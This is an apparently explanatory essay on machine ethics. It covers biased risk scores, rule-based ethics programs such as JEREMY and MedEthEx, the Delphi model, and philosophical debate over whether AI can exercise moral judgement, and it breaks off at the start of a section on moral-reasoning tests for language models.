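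Setting a threshold requires the same causal knowledge. The asthma patients' recorded risk of dying from pneumonia was low because they had received intensive care. Using this risk as p would have led doctors to withhold the care.

The formula contains moral assumptions. It puts both harms on one scale and selects the option with the lower expected total, whoever suffers the harm. If the hospital sets a single threshold, it also applies the same ratio to every patient. A pianist might consider tremors from a drug far worse than most patients would, and could reasonably refuse the drug at a risk others would accept.

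A cut-off at the 97th percentile fixes how many patients qualify, whatever their risk. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which revisits the care programme, notes that such programmes have limited capacity. Enrolling one patient unnecessarily can therefore deny another patient a place, so the harm of a false positive depends partly on who would otherwise have been enrolled.

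Designers can also influence a decision by how they order the options. In the 1980s, many travel agents used the reservation systems Sabre, owned by American Airlines, and Apollo, owned by United Airlines. Both systems favoured trips that stayed with a single airline. If a traveller flew with American from Phoenix to New York on the way to London, an American flight for the second leg would rank above a British carrier's, even though both meant changing planes in New York. Each screen showed two to five options, and agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen, although they could scroll down. Friedman and Nissenbaum describe the case in a 1996 article, which *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness* (Stoyanovich, 2024) reprints for students.

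A language model's advice can combine all these choices in one sentence. A recommendation that a doctor start treatment depends on an estimate of risk, an assumption about what the treatment does and a weighing of harms, but it may not mention any of them. With a numerical score, at least the last step, from the score to a recommendation, remains visible.

### Calculating the greatest happiness

The makers of the care software may not have thought of their label as a moral choice. Researchers in *machine ethics*, by contrast, deliberately try to give computers moral principles. One method is to take the principles from an existing moral theory.

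*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a program that applies Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. In this theory, the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest total of pleasure minus displeasure, with everyone's feelings counting equally. For each person an action affects, the user chooses one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure, which the program converts to a number from 2 to −2. The user also says how likely that feeling is, which the program converts to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results for each action.

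Suppose a patient received a wrong dose but came to no harm, and the ward is deciding whether to tell her. A user might enter these estimates:

| Action | Patient | Nurse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Keep quiet | −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.4 |

The patient would be very upset to discover a cover-up, but the user thinks she probably won't find out. JEREMY would therefore recommend keeping quiet. Most people would object that she has a right to know. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this type of failure. They say most ethicists reject the theory because it can permit violating one person's rights for a greater total good, for example by killing one person to save five.

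The answer also depends on which people the user lists. Openness about errors might make future patients safer. If the user adds five of these patients, each with a benefit of 1 × 0.5, telling the patient gets the highest score, 0.7. If the user leaves them out, the program cannot detect the omission.

Anderson and colleagues point out that a machine can do the arithmetic strictly, where people tend to estimate, and that it can stay impartial and consider every action. Anyone who disagrees with a recommendation can also find the number or principle that produced it.

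### Learning a rule from experts

Anderson and colleagues concluded that any theory with a single absolute principle is too simple. They preferred the approach of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed several *prima facie duties*, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm. Each duty holds unless a stronger one overrides it in a particular case. Ross offered no procedure except intuition for deciding which duty is stronger, and Anderson and colleagues worried that people could then rationalise whatever they wanted to do. They proposed learning a procedure from cases on which ethicists agree.

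Their program, MedEthEx, handles one dilemma. A competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties are relevant:

- *Non-maleficence*, or avoiding harm, runs from −2 if the action will probably lead to severe harm that could have been prevented, to +2 if it will probably prevent severe harm.
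- *Beneficence* runs from −2 to +2 in the same way, for improvements in the patient's quality of life.
- *Respect for autonomy* is −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that the worker thinks is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is.

A refusal counts as fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal obstacles such as pain, medication or irrational fear. Two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of benefit give 18 possible cases.

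In the first training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. Accepting his refusal scores −2 for non-maleficence and +2 for autonomy, while trying again to change his mind scores +2 and −1. The ethicists would accept his refusal because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns his own body.

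The program received four such cases with their correct answers, plus four negative examples made by swapping the two actions. It used *inductive logic programming*, a method that searches for a logical rule covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The rule it found is that the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any preventable harm or deprive the patient of a significant improvement in quality of life.

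So if the man with the infection refused the antibiotic because a high fever had confused him, the worker should try again. If a false rumour about safety leads a patient to refuse a drug that would only ease a cough, the worker should accept the refusal, even though it is not fully autonomous. Under this rule, the worker tries again in seven of the 18 cases and accepts the refusal in the other eleven.

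This rule is explicit enough for a doctor to dispute, and it is more than a list of the training cases. However, a person still has to do the hardest part of the work, which is deciding whether a frightened patient's refusal is fully autonomous before the rule applies. The method also works only where experts agree, as Anderson and colleagues state, and they chose medicine partly because its ethicists agree more than those in other fields.

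The answers to the training cases came from the published views of two bioethicists and from the ethicist on the team. Anderson and colleagues note that the emphasis on autonomy reflects a recent shift away from paternalism in medicine. If an earlier generation of doctors had labelled the religious patient's case "try again", the same program would have learned a different rule from the same facts, with no sign of an error.

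MedEthEx remained an early prototype. In *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues present a later system from the Technical University of Munich that advises on a wider range of dilemmas in medical institutions. They too had to choose a moral theory to base it on, and they explain why this is difficult.

### Learning verdicts from the public

Researchers can collect ordinary people's judgements about almost anything, rather than asking a few ethicists about one dilemma. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues assembled 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations into the Commonsense Norm Bank. The judgements came from five existing datasets, according to *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2023). Jiang and colleagues used them to train Delphi, a language model that takes a short description of a situation and returns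 a verdict.

Small changes in wording could change Delphi's judgements. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. It labelled ignoring the boss's phone call wrong during working hours, but okay for someone in a meeting. On Norm Bank examples it had not been trained on, Delphi gave the correct judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a language model that lacked Delphi's training and is now long out of date.

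"Correct" here means that Delphi agreed with the people who supplied the judgements. If those people shared a prejudice, a model that reproduced it would score higher than one that did not. Jiang and colleagues themselves report pervasive biases and inconsistencies in Delphi's answers.

Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of *descriptive ethics*, the study of what people actually consider right or wrong. Talat and colleagues object to this description in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They argue that even if the Norm Bank were a diverse and representative sample of moral opinion, it would only be useful for describing that opinion. In their view, a model that issues verdicts also creates and reinforces norms, so it is *normative* whatever its makers intend. As support, they note that "judge" is the last of the four stages that Jiang and colleagues set out for a machine ethics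 system. They also argue that because people disagree, a system whose verdicts were faithful to everyone's opinions would contradict itself.

In Hume's terms, Talat and colleagues accuse Delphi's makers of moving from "people call this wrong" to "this is wrong" without a premise that connects the two. Few would defend one possible premise, that people should do whatever most others approve of, given what majorities have approved of in the past.

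Jiang and colleagues respond to such objections in a later version of their paper. They maintain that Delphi predicts people's judgements, and that this is only part of what machine ethics needs. They appeal to the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that common moral opinion should sometimes correct a theory, and that principles of justice should sometimes overrule common opinion. In their view, Delphi supplies the common opinion, and principles would have to constrain it. Jiang and colleagues add that AI systems already make morally significant decisions, for example when they screen résumés, and that systems with no grasp of human norms are hardly safer.

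Appealing to Rawls means accepting much of the criticism, because someone must choose the principles that overrule public opinion. Delphi's wording also remains a problem, because Delphi outputs "It's wrong" rather than "most people we asked would call this wrong". The second wording would be a factual claim, which a professional could weigh like any other survey result.

### Values from text and from written principles

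Language models also acquire moral patterns from ordinary text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for these patterns inside 14 models, using a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

For each moral concern, the researchers gave a model short scenarios involving it and recorded the model's internal numbers at the end of each one. They averaged these numbers and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, which they could use to measure how strongly any text activates a concern such as loyalty. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had already labelled by moral concern, and the directions separated the concerns in line with those labels. When they added a direction to the model's internal numbers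 as it worked, its moral answers shifted predictably.

Yu and colleagues found that this structure emerges while a model learns to predict text, and that later training selectively changes it. The structure therefore includes distinctions that no developer wrote down. A model can represent loyalty internally and still give it little weight, just as an anthropologist can understand a taboo without following it. But the experiment shows that whoever controls a model's training or internal numbers can change the weight it gives to a moral concern, and a user who sees only the finished text may not notice the change.

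Developers try to control this process with written principles. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Both describe in ordinary language how a model should behave and which considerations take priority when they conflict.

In a technique that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and revises it. Further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the revised one. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and these choices replace some of the human ratings described in the first section. The trained model also answers questions on subjects that the developers' principles don't mention.

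Suppose the principles include respecting informed choices and preventing serious harm, and a nurse asks about the man who refuses the antibiotic. MedEthEx would apply a rule that the nurse could read. The language model might give a more useful answer, suggesting how to talk to the man and what to ask about his beliefs, and it could deal with details that fit none of the 18 cases. But the principles conflict here, and if the document doesn't say how to weigh them for this patient, the weighing depends on parameters that nobody can read as a rule. Because the document shows only what the developer wanted, finding out how far the model complies requires testing.

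Written principles have an advantage over a label hidden in insurance data because outsiders can criticise them before anyone comes to harm. But they still reflect one company's decisions about how to advise people in many countries and professions, whose codes of conduct may differ.

### The choice a professional inherits

In all these systems, people influenced the values by picking a label, setting a threshold, marking training cases or writing principles, some of them without noticing. The first section's conclusion that a human must supply the ethical judgement leaves open which human, and when. By the time a doctor sees a recommendation, a programmer or an insurance analyst may already have supplied much of that judgement. Whether a system that carries such values can itself exercise ethical judgement is a separate question.

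The care programme shows how much of an earlier choice can remain after a professional's review. Doctors saw information from the records and insurance claims of patients above the 55th percentile and could decide for themselves whom to recommend. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the enrolled patients with simulated alternatives.

| Way of selecting the same number of patients | Black patients |
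|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| The sickest, by prediction, among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| The highest predicted costs overall | 17.2% |
| The most predicted chronic conditions overall | 29.2% |

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, much less than a different label would have. Even that may overstate the doctors' effect, because the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors were not responsible for the whole result. Still, the mix of patients who got help was much the same as it would have been if the doctors had added nothing to the score.

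*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians using the tool may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect too little past treatment instead of good health. Doctors who know that the score ranks patients by expected cost rather than need can look for sick patients below the cut-off, which they would otherwise have no reason to do.

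## Whether a correct moral verdict amounts to ethical judgement

After a medication error, two nurses each tell a patient what happened. The first thinks the patient has a right to know. The second has heard that an auditor is coming and expects the error to come out anyway. Both do the correct thing, but the second nurse would have kept quiet if the auditor had cancelled.

A similar distinction applies to machines, between *moral performance*, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, and *moral competence*, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. MedEthEx, the program that learned a rule from ethicists' answers, performs well when it advises a doctor to accept a religious patient's refusal of an antibiotic. Several philosophers argue that such a program cannot be morally competent, however well it performs.

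### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making each decision. They began with an argument about rules. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets it out like this:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
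2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise has well-known defenders, including John McDowell, who thought that any set of moral rules, however subtle, would eventually give an answer that strikes us as wrong. Such an answer is easy to find for the rule that MedEthEx learned. Under that rule, if mild pain clouds a patient's thinking and her refusal would lead to some preventable harm, the health worker should try again after the first refusal and still after the fifth, when most people would call it harassment.

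As Philosophical Disquisitions points out, the first premise doesn't account for machine learning, where nobody has to write down the principles. Someone could still defend the argument by claiming that no computable procedure can match a good judge, but that claim is much stronger than McDowell's and doesn't follow from the failure of written rules.

Purves and his colleagues' second argument grants that machines might decide well. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, summarises it and calls it unsound. With its assumptions spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

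1. Whoever makes a life-or-death decision ought to make it for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes an attitude, such as the belief that something counts in favour of the action.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So it is wrong to let a machine make the decision, even if it decides as well as a person would.

Purves and his colleagues compare the weapon to a sociopathic soldier. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to war even if he broke no rules.

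In reply, Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a slow soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no grasp of moral reasons that does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, the soldier would pick 150 more wrong targets than the machine, and someone who still prefers him has to explain why his better reasons are worth those mistakes. Another reply, in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022), is that real soldiers sometimes act for bad reasons, such as hatred, whereas a machine without reasons cannot. Purves and his colleagues accept that a large enough advantage in accuracy could outweigh their objection.

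Both replies concern whether to use the machine. Neither shows that it exercises judgement, since a device can hit fewer wrong targets without having any reasons. But the argument has less force against software that only gives advice. If a doctor reads a recommendation and withdraws a treatment because the patient refused it, she acts for the right reason, wherever the suggestion came from. The problem arises if her only reason is that the software recommended withdrawal.

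### Commitment to the world

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a broader argument in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the same theme, he distinguishes *reckoning*, the calculating rationality at which computers excel, from *judgment*, deliberative thought that is suited to its situation and "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Smith expects AI to produce reckoning systems that change the world, but he argues that nothing in AI as currently conceived comes close to judgment.

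Smith's argument depends on what commitment involves. According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, he borrows the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase that computers don't "give a damn", meaning that the outcome of their reckoning doesn't matter to them. Krishnan (2020) places both men in a tradition that draws on Martin Heidegger's existential phenomenology to explain what it is to be intelligent.

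A doctor who wrongly predicted that a patient would recover has a reason to go back to the bedside, because she cares what happens to him. Training penalises software for wrong predictions, but the penalty only adjusts its parameters. Nothing goes badly for the software when a patient dies, so Smith could accept the first section's entire account of training and keep his conclusion.

Chakravarti, who studies juries, applies Smith's distinction to criminal trials. She discusses the 2026 film *Mercy*, in which an AI judge gives a defendant a guilt score of 97.5%, which he must lower to 92% to live. Chakravarti argues that such a score measures only the amount of doubt. Jurors also have to ask what kind of doubt they have, and whether it calls for more discussion or means that the evidence is insufficient. She cites the legal scholar James Whitman, who traces the reasonable-doubt standard to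 medieval Christian jurors who were afraid of taking on a task that belonged to God. Whitman suggests that requiring a unanimous verdict let twelve people share the moral burden.

A better output could remove part of this contrast. If a program reported that its 97.5% figure depended almost entirely on one eyewitness, the jurors would know what kind of doubt they had. But no change to the output would let the program share the burden.

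Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, replies that Smith's conception of judgment is highly idealised. It may be a suitable standard for intelligence, she argues, but it doesn't settle when and how people should use AI. A juror who votes to convict because he wants to go home lacks the commitment Smith requires, but his vote still counts. Hospitals hope their doctors have this commitment but don't test for it. If the standard excludes many working professionals, a machine's failure to meet it is a weak argument against giving the machine a particular task. Pamuk adds that people worried about calculation displacing judgment long before AI.

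### Values and feelings

Carissa Véliz has a more specific explanation of what computers lack, which is that they feel nothing. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures that behave exactly as people do, giving to charity and breaking promises, but have no experiences. She argues that such creatures could not be moral agents, and that algorithms resemble them in the relevant way. Her reasoning comes down to this:

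1. To act for a moral reason, a being must value something, such as other people's freedom from pain.
2. Only a being that can feel is able to value anything.
3. Algorithms do not feel.
4. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons.

One of her examples is a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and carries it for them. In her view, the person's struggle is an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no desire to help and no idea what sore arms feel like. At most, its values are "items on a list", perhaps with numbers to rank them. This description fits JEREMY, the utilitarian program, fairly well, since a patient's distress entered its calculation as a −2 that a user had selected.

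The second premise comes from Hume, who held that beliefs move people to act morally only when joined by sentiment. For Véliz, knowing roughly what pain and pleasure are like is enough, so someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. She cites psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but lack moral emotions such as guilt, as evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce moral agency.

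Some of Véliz's other evidence is now dated. In 2021, she wrote that people could not persuade an algorithm with good reasons and could only program it differently. That is true of a hiring tool, but a user can now change a language model's answer by objecting to it. Véliz could respond that the objection is just another input. She would then have to explain how changing an answer this way differs from changing someone's mind with a reason, and functionalists doubt that it always does.

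### The functionalist reply

*Functionalism* is the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of what causes it and what it causes, not because of what it is made of or how it feels. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, uses this view to answer both Véliz and Purves et al. She examines each capacity that moral agency requires and argues that none of them needs consciousness.

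Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country normally feels nothing in particular about it, but the belief affects what she does, such as packing her passport for Zurich. Semler notes that many philosophers treat desire similarly, defining it by how it combines with belief to produce action. This account is also Humean. Semler and Véliz can therefore both appeal to Hume and reach opposite conclusions, because Véliz thinks that the sentiment has to be felt.

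Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose a program is asked whether doctors should switch off a patient's ventilator, and the patient's file contains his signed refusal of ventilation. The program would have to identify the refusal as morally relevant, count it in favour of switching off the ventilator, and reach a different conclusion if the signature turned out to be forged. Semler argues that an agent could do all of this without feeling anything.

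The hardest case for Semler is pain, since a being that has never felt any seems to lack something important. She grants that such a being would lack the first-person part of the concept. But it could still know how pain changes people's behaviour, that they want the pain to stop and that causing it is usually wrong, which she considers enough for the being to work out its obligations. We understand that making an octopus suffer is wrong, although we have no idea what its suffering is like. Experience can also mislead, as when someone who has been sad extrapolates from her own sadness and badly misjudges what depression is like.

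Véliz could answer that everyone in these examples has felt something. Semler admits that her examples do not rule out that some minimum of experience is necessary. No existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that such a being is possible remains partly speculative. But she thinks she has at least shifted the burden of proof. She does not claim that current AI systems have moral concepts.

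Véliz gives two answers to the functionalist objection. The first is that a program can only act on proxies for moral reasons. If a programmer uses crying as a proxy for suffering and sets the program to avoid making people cry, it will rule out vaccinating children. The care programme that used medical costs as a proxy for need shows how serious this problem can be. However, the problem comes from a poor choice of target, and a conscious manager who judges doctors by their patients' complaints makes the same mistake.

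Her second answer is that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who built them will escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it doesn't show that algorithms aren't moral agents. She also thinks that punishing a robot would be only for show, because the robot would lose nothing it valued. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that blame would still be useful, since military robots will make mistakes and should be able to interpret and respond to people's expressions of blame. Such a robot could learn from blame as it does from any other correction, without suffering from it.

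The simpler objection that a machine's output is "only mathematics" does not settle whether the process behind it represents anything. That depends on how the states of the process relate to the thing represented and on what they do in the system, and the word "mathematics" describes neither. A nurse's decision to tell a patient about an error depends on charged particles crossing the membranes of her brain cells. A complete description of those particles would not mention the patient's right to know, but it would be odd to conclude that the nurse had no reasons. Likewise, a chess program threatens its opponent's queen only by switching transistors on and off.

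This defence also rules out an inference in the other direction. A paragraph about respect for patients doesn't establish that the program which produced it responded to considerations of respect. Freire and colleagues recommend separating what a system observably does from claims about its underlying capacities, and assessing each capacity on its own evidence. Evidence of sensitivity to reasons would include a verdict that changes when a morally relevant fact changes and stays the same when only an irrelevant one does.

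### Growing up among people

DeVita argues in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* that high-stakes decisions require moral knowledge that comes from experience. Such decisions have a factual side and a moral side, and the moral side is about what people owe one another. We learn this by living with other people and watching how they treat each other, and what we learn is less like a set of facts than like knowing how to move one's own body. Because a machine cannot have such experiences, DeVita concludes that it cannot have this knowledge.

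DeVita's main example is an emergency department that receives more casualties from a road pile-up than its staff can treat. The doctors go back and forth between the medical facts and their obligations, and revise their provisional conclusions as the situation changes. DeVita doubts that anyone could express this process in text, numbers or data structures.

He considers an opposing proposal by the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg for deciding who receives a donated kidney. They would use surveys to learn which features people consider morally relevant, correct the data for bias, and train a system on the corrected judgements together with ethical rules. Age and time on the waiting list would count, but race would not. People disagree about some other features, such as a history of alcohol abuse.

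Applying Hume's law, DeVita objects that what people in a dataset judge to be right may not be right. He adds that even a perfect list of relevant features would leave open how much each one counts, for example whether a patient's health matters more than how long she has waited. But the members of a transplant committee, with decades of social experience, can also be wrong together and disagree about the weights. So neither difficulty shows that experience provides what the machine lacks.

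A stronger reply is that people can pass on what they learned from experience. Language models acquire causal knowledge from written reports of experiments they did not run, and people have also written a great deal about how it feels to be lied to or to wait for news. Medical students learn from such accounts before they give a family bad news. DeVita finds it "hard to imagine" how a machine could acquire relational moral knowledge, but that is weak evidence that it is impossible.

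It is unclear how much of this knowledge has been written down. An experienced doctor may notice that a patient looks at her son before answering each question. A camera could record the look, but someone has to know that it matters, and the people who know this may never have written it down. DeVita's argument is more convincing as a warning about such gaps than as proof that no machine could fill them, and he himself recommends caution.

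### How people reach their verdicts

These arguments compare machines with people who judge well and know why. DeVita concedes that people often rationalise their decisions afterwards, and that it is hard to identify one's real reasons for a choice. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people typically reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and then reason to justify them. Semler also observes that intuitions often drive moral judgements, and that even philosophers struggle to hold fully coherent ethical views.

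A doctor may see at once that a son is putting pressure on his mother, yet need ten minutes to put it into words. Requiring her to have the reasons in mind first seems too strict a test of ethical judgement. Her verdict counts as ethical judgement if it depends on the pressure, meaning that she would have reacted differently had the son merely been shy.

A machine could meet this weaker standard without consciously going through any reasons. It could also fail to meet it, if its verdict depended on the patient's surname or the wording of the question. So the comparison with people shows that it is unfair to require machines to go through reasons consciously, but it doesn't show that any machine meets the weaker standard.

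### Belief, feeling and motivation

The disagreement also depends on *metaethics*, the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgements as "where thought becomes practical", with one side that resembles belief and another that resembles wanting. Philosophers disagree about which side is essential.

*Cognitivists* hold that a moral judgement is a belief, which can be true or false. If so, a machine's output can be evidence for a moral judgement, as a laboratory result is evidence for a diagnosis. Suppose a program gives the right moral verdict 90% of the time, whichever verdict is right. A doctor should then multiply her odds in favour of whatever it recommends by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If she thought there was a 50% chance that withdrawing a treatment was right, and the program recommends withdrawing it, she should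 now be 90% confident. If she started at 10%, her odds go from 1:9 to 1:1, so she should be 50% confident. The program's verdict can be evidence even if the program understands nothing, just as a barometer reading is evidence of rain.

It is hard to establish that the program is right 90% of the time. A pathologist can check a scan against a biopsy, but nobody has an independent set of correct answers for ethics. Researchers can compare the program's verdicts with those of thoughtful people on cases where those people agree, but reliability on such cases may not carry over to the disputed ones, where a doctor most needs help.

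Other views on which moral judgements are beliefs have different implications. *Relativists* think that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of some group. On this view, a model such as Delphi, trained on the public's verdicts, could provide good evidence of what is right by the standards of the people who supplied them. *Error theorists* think that all moral claims of this kind are false, in which case no machine or person can provide evidence that one is true.

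*Non-cognitivists* hold that someone who calls a cover-up wrong is fundamentally expressing disapproval or a commitment to act in a certain way, rather than a belief about some moral fact. A machine without attitudes has none to express, so its verdict could at most describe the attitudes of others, for example that most people would disapprove. Whether a machine could have such attitudes is part of the dispute between Véliz and Semler. A machine that feels nothing cannot disapprove if disapproval has to be felt, but perhaps it can if disapproval is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour.

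Non-cognitivism doesn't make a machine's advice worthless either. The non-cognitivists Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have tried to explain how moral attitudes can be better or worse informed, and why it makes sense to call a moral claim true. If they succeed, a doctor can treat some advisers as more reliable than others even though her own judgement isn't simply a belief.

*Motivational internalists* hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is at least slightly motivated to do it. On this view, a program that outputs "withdraw treatment" but has no tendency to act on it has not made a moral judgement, even if the verdict is correct. It is harder to say whether an agent that also cancelled the next dose would have made one. *Externalists* reply that people sometimes judge sincerely and don't care, as an exhausted doctor might. If they are right, a program's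 lack of motivation doesn't rule out its making moral judgements.

### Taking someone's word for it

If the cognitivists are right and a program's moral verdicts are more reliable than a certain doctor's, should she follow its recommendations just because it makes them? Adopting a moral view on someone else's authority is called *moral deference*. Few people mind if a doctor defers to a pharmacist about how two drugs interact, but many are uneasy if she defers to anyone about whether to let a patient die.

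The philosopher Alison Hills explains the unease by distinguishing knowledge from understanding. Another person's word can give the doctor knowledge that an action is right, but not *moral understanding*, a grasp of why it is right. If she acts without that grasp, she isn't responding to what makes the action right, so the argument from the right reasons now applies to her. Semler lists the six abilities by which Hills defines such understanding. Where p is a moral conclusion and q is the reason for it, a person who understands why p can:

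- follow someone else's explanation of why p
- explain it in her own words
- conclude p when given q
- draw a similar conclusion, p′, from a similar reason, q′
- give q as the reason when told p
- give q′ as the reason when told p′.

Defenders of moral testimony think this requirement is too demanding or misplaced. David Enoch argues that someone who refuses to defer to a more reliable judge puts others at greater risk of being wronged. If the doctor is right 80% of the time and her adviser 90%, relying on her own understanding would lead to about 100 more wrong decisions in every 1,000, and her patients would suffer the consequences. Paulina Sliwa says that Hills confuses moral understanding with the ability to articulate it. According to Semler, Sliwa equates moral understanding with knowing right from wrong, which people can sometimes do without being able to say why.

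Enoch's argument is strong when a decision can't wait and everyone knows who judges better. But the reliability of moral advice is hard to establish, and a doctor who never practises her own judgement will gradually lose the ability to notice when the advice is bad. She also has duties that a correct decision alone doesn't fulfil, such as explaining the decision to the family. Hills's list of abilities is useful even to someone who rejects her theory, because a doctor needs those abilities in her work.

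### Told to withdraw treatment

A 78-year-old man has been on a ventilator for three weeks after a severe stroke. On Wednesday, a program that has read his records gives his doctor a recommendation: "Withdraw treatment." In a second version of this invented case, it gives her the same recommendation with four considerations:

- Two years ago, he wrote that he would not want to live permanently on a ventilator.
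- Two neurologists expect that he will never communicate again.
- He grimaces whenever the nurses clear his airway, which they do several times a day.
- His daughter has asked the doctors to wait for her brother, who arrives from abroad on Friday.

If the doctor has only the verdict, she can follow it, ignore it or start again from the records. The list lets her check each item. She might find that the neurologists wrote their opinions before the latest scan, or that the man signed his statement during a depression he later recovered from.

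On Thursday, the patient squeezes the doctor's hand twice when she asks him to. With the list, she can see at once that this casts doubt on the neurologists' prediction, and perhaps on whether his statement about living permanently on a ventilator applies yet. Working out what follows from slightly different facts is the fourth of Hills's abilities. With only the verdict, she could not tell whether the squeeze should change anything, so she would have to run the program again and trust it again.

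She may also accept every item and weigh them differently. Waiting for the brother means two more days of discomfort for the patient, which she may accept so that his son can say goodbye. She would then withdraw treatment on Friday evening. "Withdraw treatment" didn't specify when, and the fourth consideration made it clear that the timing was also a choice.

Even a doctor who cares only about getting the right answer can use the program's reasons. Suppose she was undecided before she read the bare verdict and, because the program is 90% reliable, is now 90% confident in withdrawal. The daughter then tells her that last month her father said he had changed his mind about ventilators. The doctor thinks she would be three times as likely to hear this if withdrawal were wrong as if it were right. If the program did not have this information, her confidence should fall to 75%, as her odds go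 from 9:1 to 3:1. If the daughter had already told a nurse, and the program read the nurse's note and gave it proper weight, the doctor should stay at 90%. She cannot tell from a bare verdict which case applies, so she cannot properly combine it with what she learns herself.

A language model can write a plausible list of reasons for either conclusion, and those reasons may not have influenced its verdict. The doctor can still weigh them herself, because a patient's written refusal counts in favour of withdrawal whether or not it affected the program. The greater danger is that she takes a sensible list as a sign that the program's verdicts are generally sound.

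An incomplete list can also mislead her more than no list would. If the program had left out the brother, the other three items would have looked like a complete case for acting on Wednesday. A doctor who receives only two words at least knows that she still has to find the reasons.

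## How language models perform in tests of moral reasoning

The doctor with the ventilated patient can use a list of considerations even if the program that wrote it understands nothing. How much she should rely on the list, or on the verdict that comes with it, depends on how well such programs perform on moral problems. Researchers have tested language models on hundreds of them and still disagree about the results, partly because they disagree about what a test should measure.

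### Performance, competence and imitation

In a February 2026 article in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities argue that existing tests show at most moral performance, not moral competence. Freire and colleagues trace the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language (competence) from their use of it on a particular occasion (performance).

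A model that performs well without moral competence may fail when the questions change, like a student who has memorised the answers to last year's exam. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, Haas and colleagues think competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. May does not believe current systems have it, though he thinks future ones might.

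Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for competence. The first, which they call the *facsimile problem*, is that a model may reproduce patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the case. The training data include the standard dilemmas of moral philosophy and much commentary on them, so a good answer to a standard dilemma is weak evidence of reasoning.

Another obstacle is that many details can affect a moral judgement. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent judge has to know which details matter and how they affect one another. Pluralism is a further obstacle because norms differ between cultures and fields of activity, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without applying any of them consistently.

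Haas and colleagues propose *adversarial tests* to distinguish moral reasoning from imitation. These tests use unfamiliar cases designed so that a model that only matches patterns will get them wrong. In one example, reported in Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The case resembles incest because the child's genetic father is also the father of the man who will raise it. But the usual objections to incest mostly don't apply, so a model that condemns the donation as incest has probably responded to the resemblance.

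They would also run each case many times with one detail changed. For the ventilator case, a tester might change the date of the patient's written refusal from two years ago to twenty, which should matter, or move the daughter's request from the morning to the afternoon, which should not. The tester would also vary the format, since models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. Better case design cannot solve the problem of pluralism, and Haas and colleagues suggest that developing tests for different cultures may take an international effort.

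### Advice that people rate highly

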